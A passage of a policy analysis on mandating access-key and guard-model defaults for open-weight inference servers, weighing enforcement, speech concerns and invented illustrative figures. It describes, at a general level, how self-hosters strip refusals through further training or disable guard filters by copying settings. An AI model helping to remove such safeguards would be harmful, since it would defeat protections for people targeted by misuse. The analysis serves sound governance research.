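Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and three partly effective: evidence from secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits. The rating for rate limits looks too high, because it assumes the state still needs a commercial platform to operate at scale. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a possible counterexample: the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on classified networks with no outside connection, and it has no usage policy to negotiate with OpenAI.

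Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources, but the ratings rest on evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and, as Ansari acknowledges, don't cover self-hosting. They therefore don't show that safer defaults in serving software would work. Even a deployer with little skill can remove a filter from their own server by copying a setting from a forum, whereas an equally unskilled customer can't remove one that runs on Anthropic's machines.

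The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were and agreed on five, but nobody repeated the ratings in the table.

Further training can remove refusals and other controls inside the model. Ansari points out that external controls, such as a separate guard model or a platform's power to suspend an account, can survive that training. This holds only while someone other than the person retraining the model runs those controls. On a self-hosted server, that person usually controls the guard model and the server too.

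One reply is that a rule can be worthwhile even if determined people evade it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article, defends a ban on dangerous models this way, arguing that people would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the model, or a cloud company to run it, and that US law can reach both. Most people also get serving software from a few well-known sources. The comparison is weaker for an opt-out default, because the deployer can lawfully switch it off and doesn't need to find a banned copy. A mandated default can still reduce carelessness, but it can't stop someone who intends harm.

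### What a server can't tell from a request

A request to an inference server contains no reliable evidence of who is asking or why. The server also may not be responsible for controlling access, because many organisations handle that elsewhere.

*LLMoxie* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific software. Its LiteLLM gateway handles authentication, rate limits and budgets for each user and team. Models behind the gateway can run on three companies' clouds or on an institution's own machines with vLLM. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar service on shared supercomputing equipment. Users get keys through a separate access system, requests pass through LiteLLM, and new models are vetted before administrators add them.

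Requiring a key on the inference server would give both organisations a little extra work, since someone would have to configure the gateway to send it. A law could avoid that work by letting deployers declare that a proxy handles access, as long as the server stayed closed to outsiders until they made the declaration.

Such a declaration would not make a compulsory content filter workable, because deployers disagree about what the filter should block as well as which program should run it.

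### Would volunteers walk away?

Gadget Review's *California’s Age Verification Hits A Speed Bump* reports that the developers of MidnightBSD, a free operating system, said they might bar Californians from using it rather than comply with the state's age verification law. The law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child, which could ruin a project with no income.

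Maintainers of the main inference servers are better placed to cope, because companies pay many of them. Generating a random key is also much less work than collecting everyone's age.

The risk is greater for small projects and for unpaid contributors, who still make nearly a third of the changes to llama.cpp. Legal duties bring record-keeping and worries about liability even when the technical task is easy. A government could apply the rule only to organisations that earn money from the software, as the EU does, but the rule would then not cover most community releases. Grants would avoid the threat of penalties, but maintainers could refuse them.

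### Lawful speech

EFF opposed the California bill even with the exemption for open-source systems. It argues that age checks create barriers to lawful speech, threaten anonymity and push services to collect sensitive data.

EFF was writing about age checks, not AI, but the concern about speech applies more strongly to a compulsory content filter, which would block text directly. Guard models flag some harmless requests, and people have lawful reasons to ask about drugs, weapons or sex. In the United States, a law requiring such a filter on privately owned computers would probably face a constitutional challenge.

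Letting people turn the filter off would reduce the burden on them, but officials would still decide which lawful answers a program withholds by default. Requiring a key doesn't raise this problem, because the owner and anyone they invite can ask the model whatever they like.

### Could suppliers comply without making anything safer?

In a recent example, US agencies had to collect statements on secure development from software suppliers until January. Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, called the requirement burdensome in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments".

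In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who heads the software security group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. SAFECode worried mainly that the rule covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. Lipner also confirms that a supplier had to state that it followed the listed practices, but didn't have to show that a newly installed copy of its product was safe.

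An access rule could require a test of the product itself. An inspector would install the server as its documentation describes, send requests without a key from another machine, and record which functions respond. This test would catch the functions that vLLM's key doesn't protect, but a rule that only required the server to "support authentication" would miss them. Vought's memorandum leaves agencies free to set their own requirements, so a large agency could adopt such a test without a new law.

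A test for a content filter would be much harder to write. The regulator would have to choose the forbidden categories, the sample requests, the share of forbidden requests the filter must catch and the share of harmless ones it may block. A supplier could then tune a cheap filter to pass the test, even if it worked poorly on real traffic.

### Where the organisations stand

Open-source groups have mostly campaigned about models, not serving software. In July 2026 a large group of companies and foundations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that warns against "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, OpenClaw, LangChain and Open WebUI, as well as backers of all four leading inference servers (Ollama, Hugging Face, Inferact, Red Hat, RadixArk and LMSYS).

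The letter accepts that modified models are hard to trace, and asks for protections against "real and demonstrated harms". It doesn't discuss inference server defaults. Requiring an access key by default would fit its principles, because strangers have demonstrably used open servers and a key doesn't restrict which models people may run. The signatories still might not welcome a legal requirement. Ollama has repeatedly declined to add a key voluntarily.

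The foundations prefer shared tools and voluntary standards. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation announces that it has joined an alliance with NVIDIA and others to make open models and agent software safer. NVIDIA is contributing a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit. IBM describes a security baseline for open-source AI projects that is deliberately flexible, to suit projects of different sizes and maturity. A baseline like this could recommend closing access by default, and maintainers who agreed could adopt it quickly. It would have little effect on maintainers who had already considered and rejected a key.

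Mozilla has come closest to treating serving software as a policy question. Lee and colleagues reviewed responses to a US government consultation on open models in 2024 and found that only Mozilla argued that openness also depends on infrastructure and governance. However, Mozilla was concerned with openness rather than safe defaults. AI safety institutes don't appear to have taken a public position on the defaults of inference servers.

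### Three deployers

Suppose a law required every inference server to have two defaults, either of which deployers could switch off. The access default would create a key when the server first starts and reject requests from outsiders who don't have it. The content default would run a guard model and block whatever it flags.

A careless deployer follows the quick-start instructions and never opens the settings. They keep the key unless those instructions disable it, and they keep the guard if the machine has enough memory for it. If the server runs out of memory, they search for the error message and paste in whatever fixes it, which may be the setting that removes the guard.

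A deployer focused on costs removes any setting that wastes money or time. They keep the API key check because it adds almost no expense, unless an important application can't send a key. The guard model takes up memory and slows the service, so they remove it unless an offensive answer could lose them a customer.

A hostile deployer, who wants to use the model to cause harm, removes the guard. They keep the key, because it stops other people from using their machine but doesn't restrict their own use.

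Suppose criminals use self-hosted models to write scam messages in 1,000 cases. In some cases they use a server that a careless or cost-driven deployer has left open, and in the others they run their own. The following percentages are invented to show how much the mix of these cases matters, and those for the content default allow for scams that the guard misses.

| Who runs the server | Cases the access default stops | Cases the content default stops |
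|---|---|---|
| Careless deployer | 90% | 60% |
| Cost-driven deployer | 80% | 10% |
| Hostile deployer | 0% | 0% |

If *c* is the share of cases on careless deployers' servers and *d* the share on cost-driven deployers' servers, the access default stops 0.9*c* + 0.8*d* of all cases and the content default stops 0.6*c* + 0.1*d*. The next table applies these formulas to three mixes, which are also invented.

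| Careless / cost-driven / hostile | Stopped by the access default | Stopped by the content default |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 790 | 440 |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 740 | 190 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 170 | 70 |

The access default is nearly as effective with cost-driven deployers as with careless ones, because neither group has much reason to remove it. The content default loses more than half its effect when most deployers are cost-driven. Neither default has much effect when most of the criminals run their own servers.

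These figures probably overstate the benefit of the access default, because criminals who lose an open server can look for another or rent a machine. If half of them did so and carried on, the 790 cases in the first row would fall to 395. The rest might still give up or pay more, and the original owner would no longer supply the computing power.

The ranking can reverse for a different type of harm. Suppose the 1,000 cases were instead customers receiving dangerous advice from companies' public chatbots. A key would prevent none of this harm because the companies want those customers to have access, but a guard could prevent some of it. This is the best argument for a content default. However, a government could require the company offering the chatbot to use a guard, since that company is better able to choose a suitable one, without regulating the inference server.

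Nobody has measured how many server owners are careless and how many are criminals. The traces that strangers left on open Ollama servers suggest that many owners weren't paying attention, but a scan of open servers provides little evidence about criminals who keep their own machines closed. If those criminals cause most of the harm, new defaults will barely reduce it. Platform operators could still close the accounts of criminals who rent machines, and publishers could assess a model's risks before release. Neither measure would stop someone who already has the model and owns the hardware.
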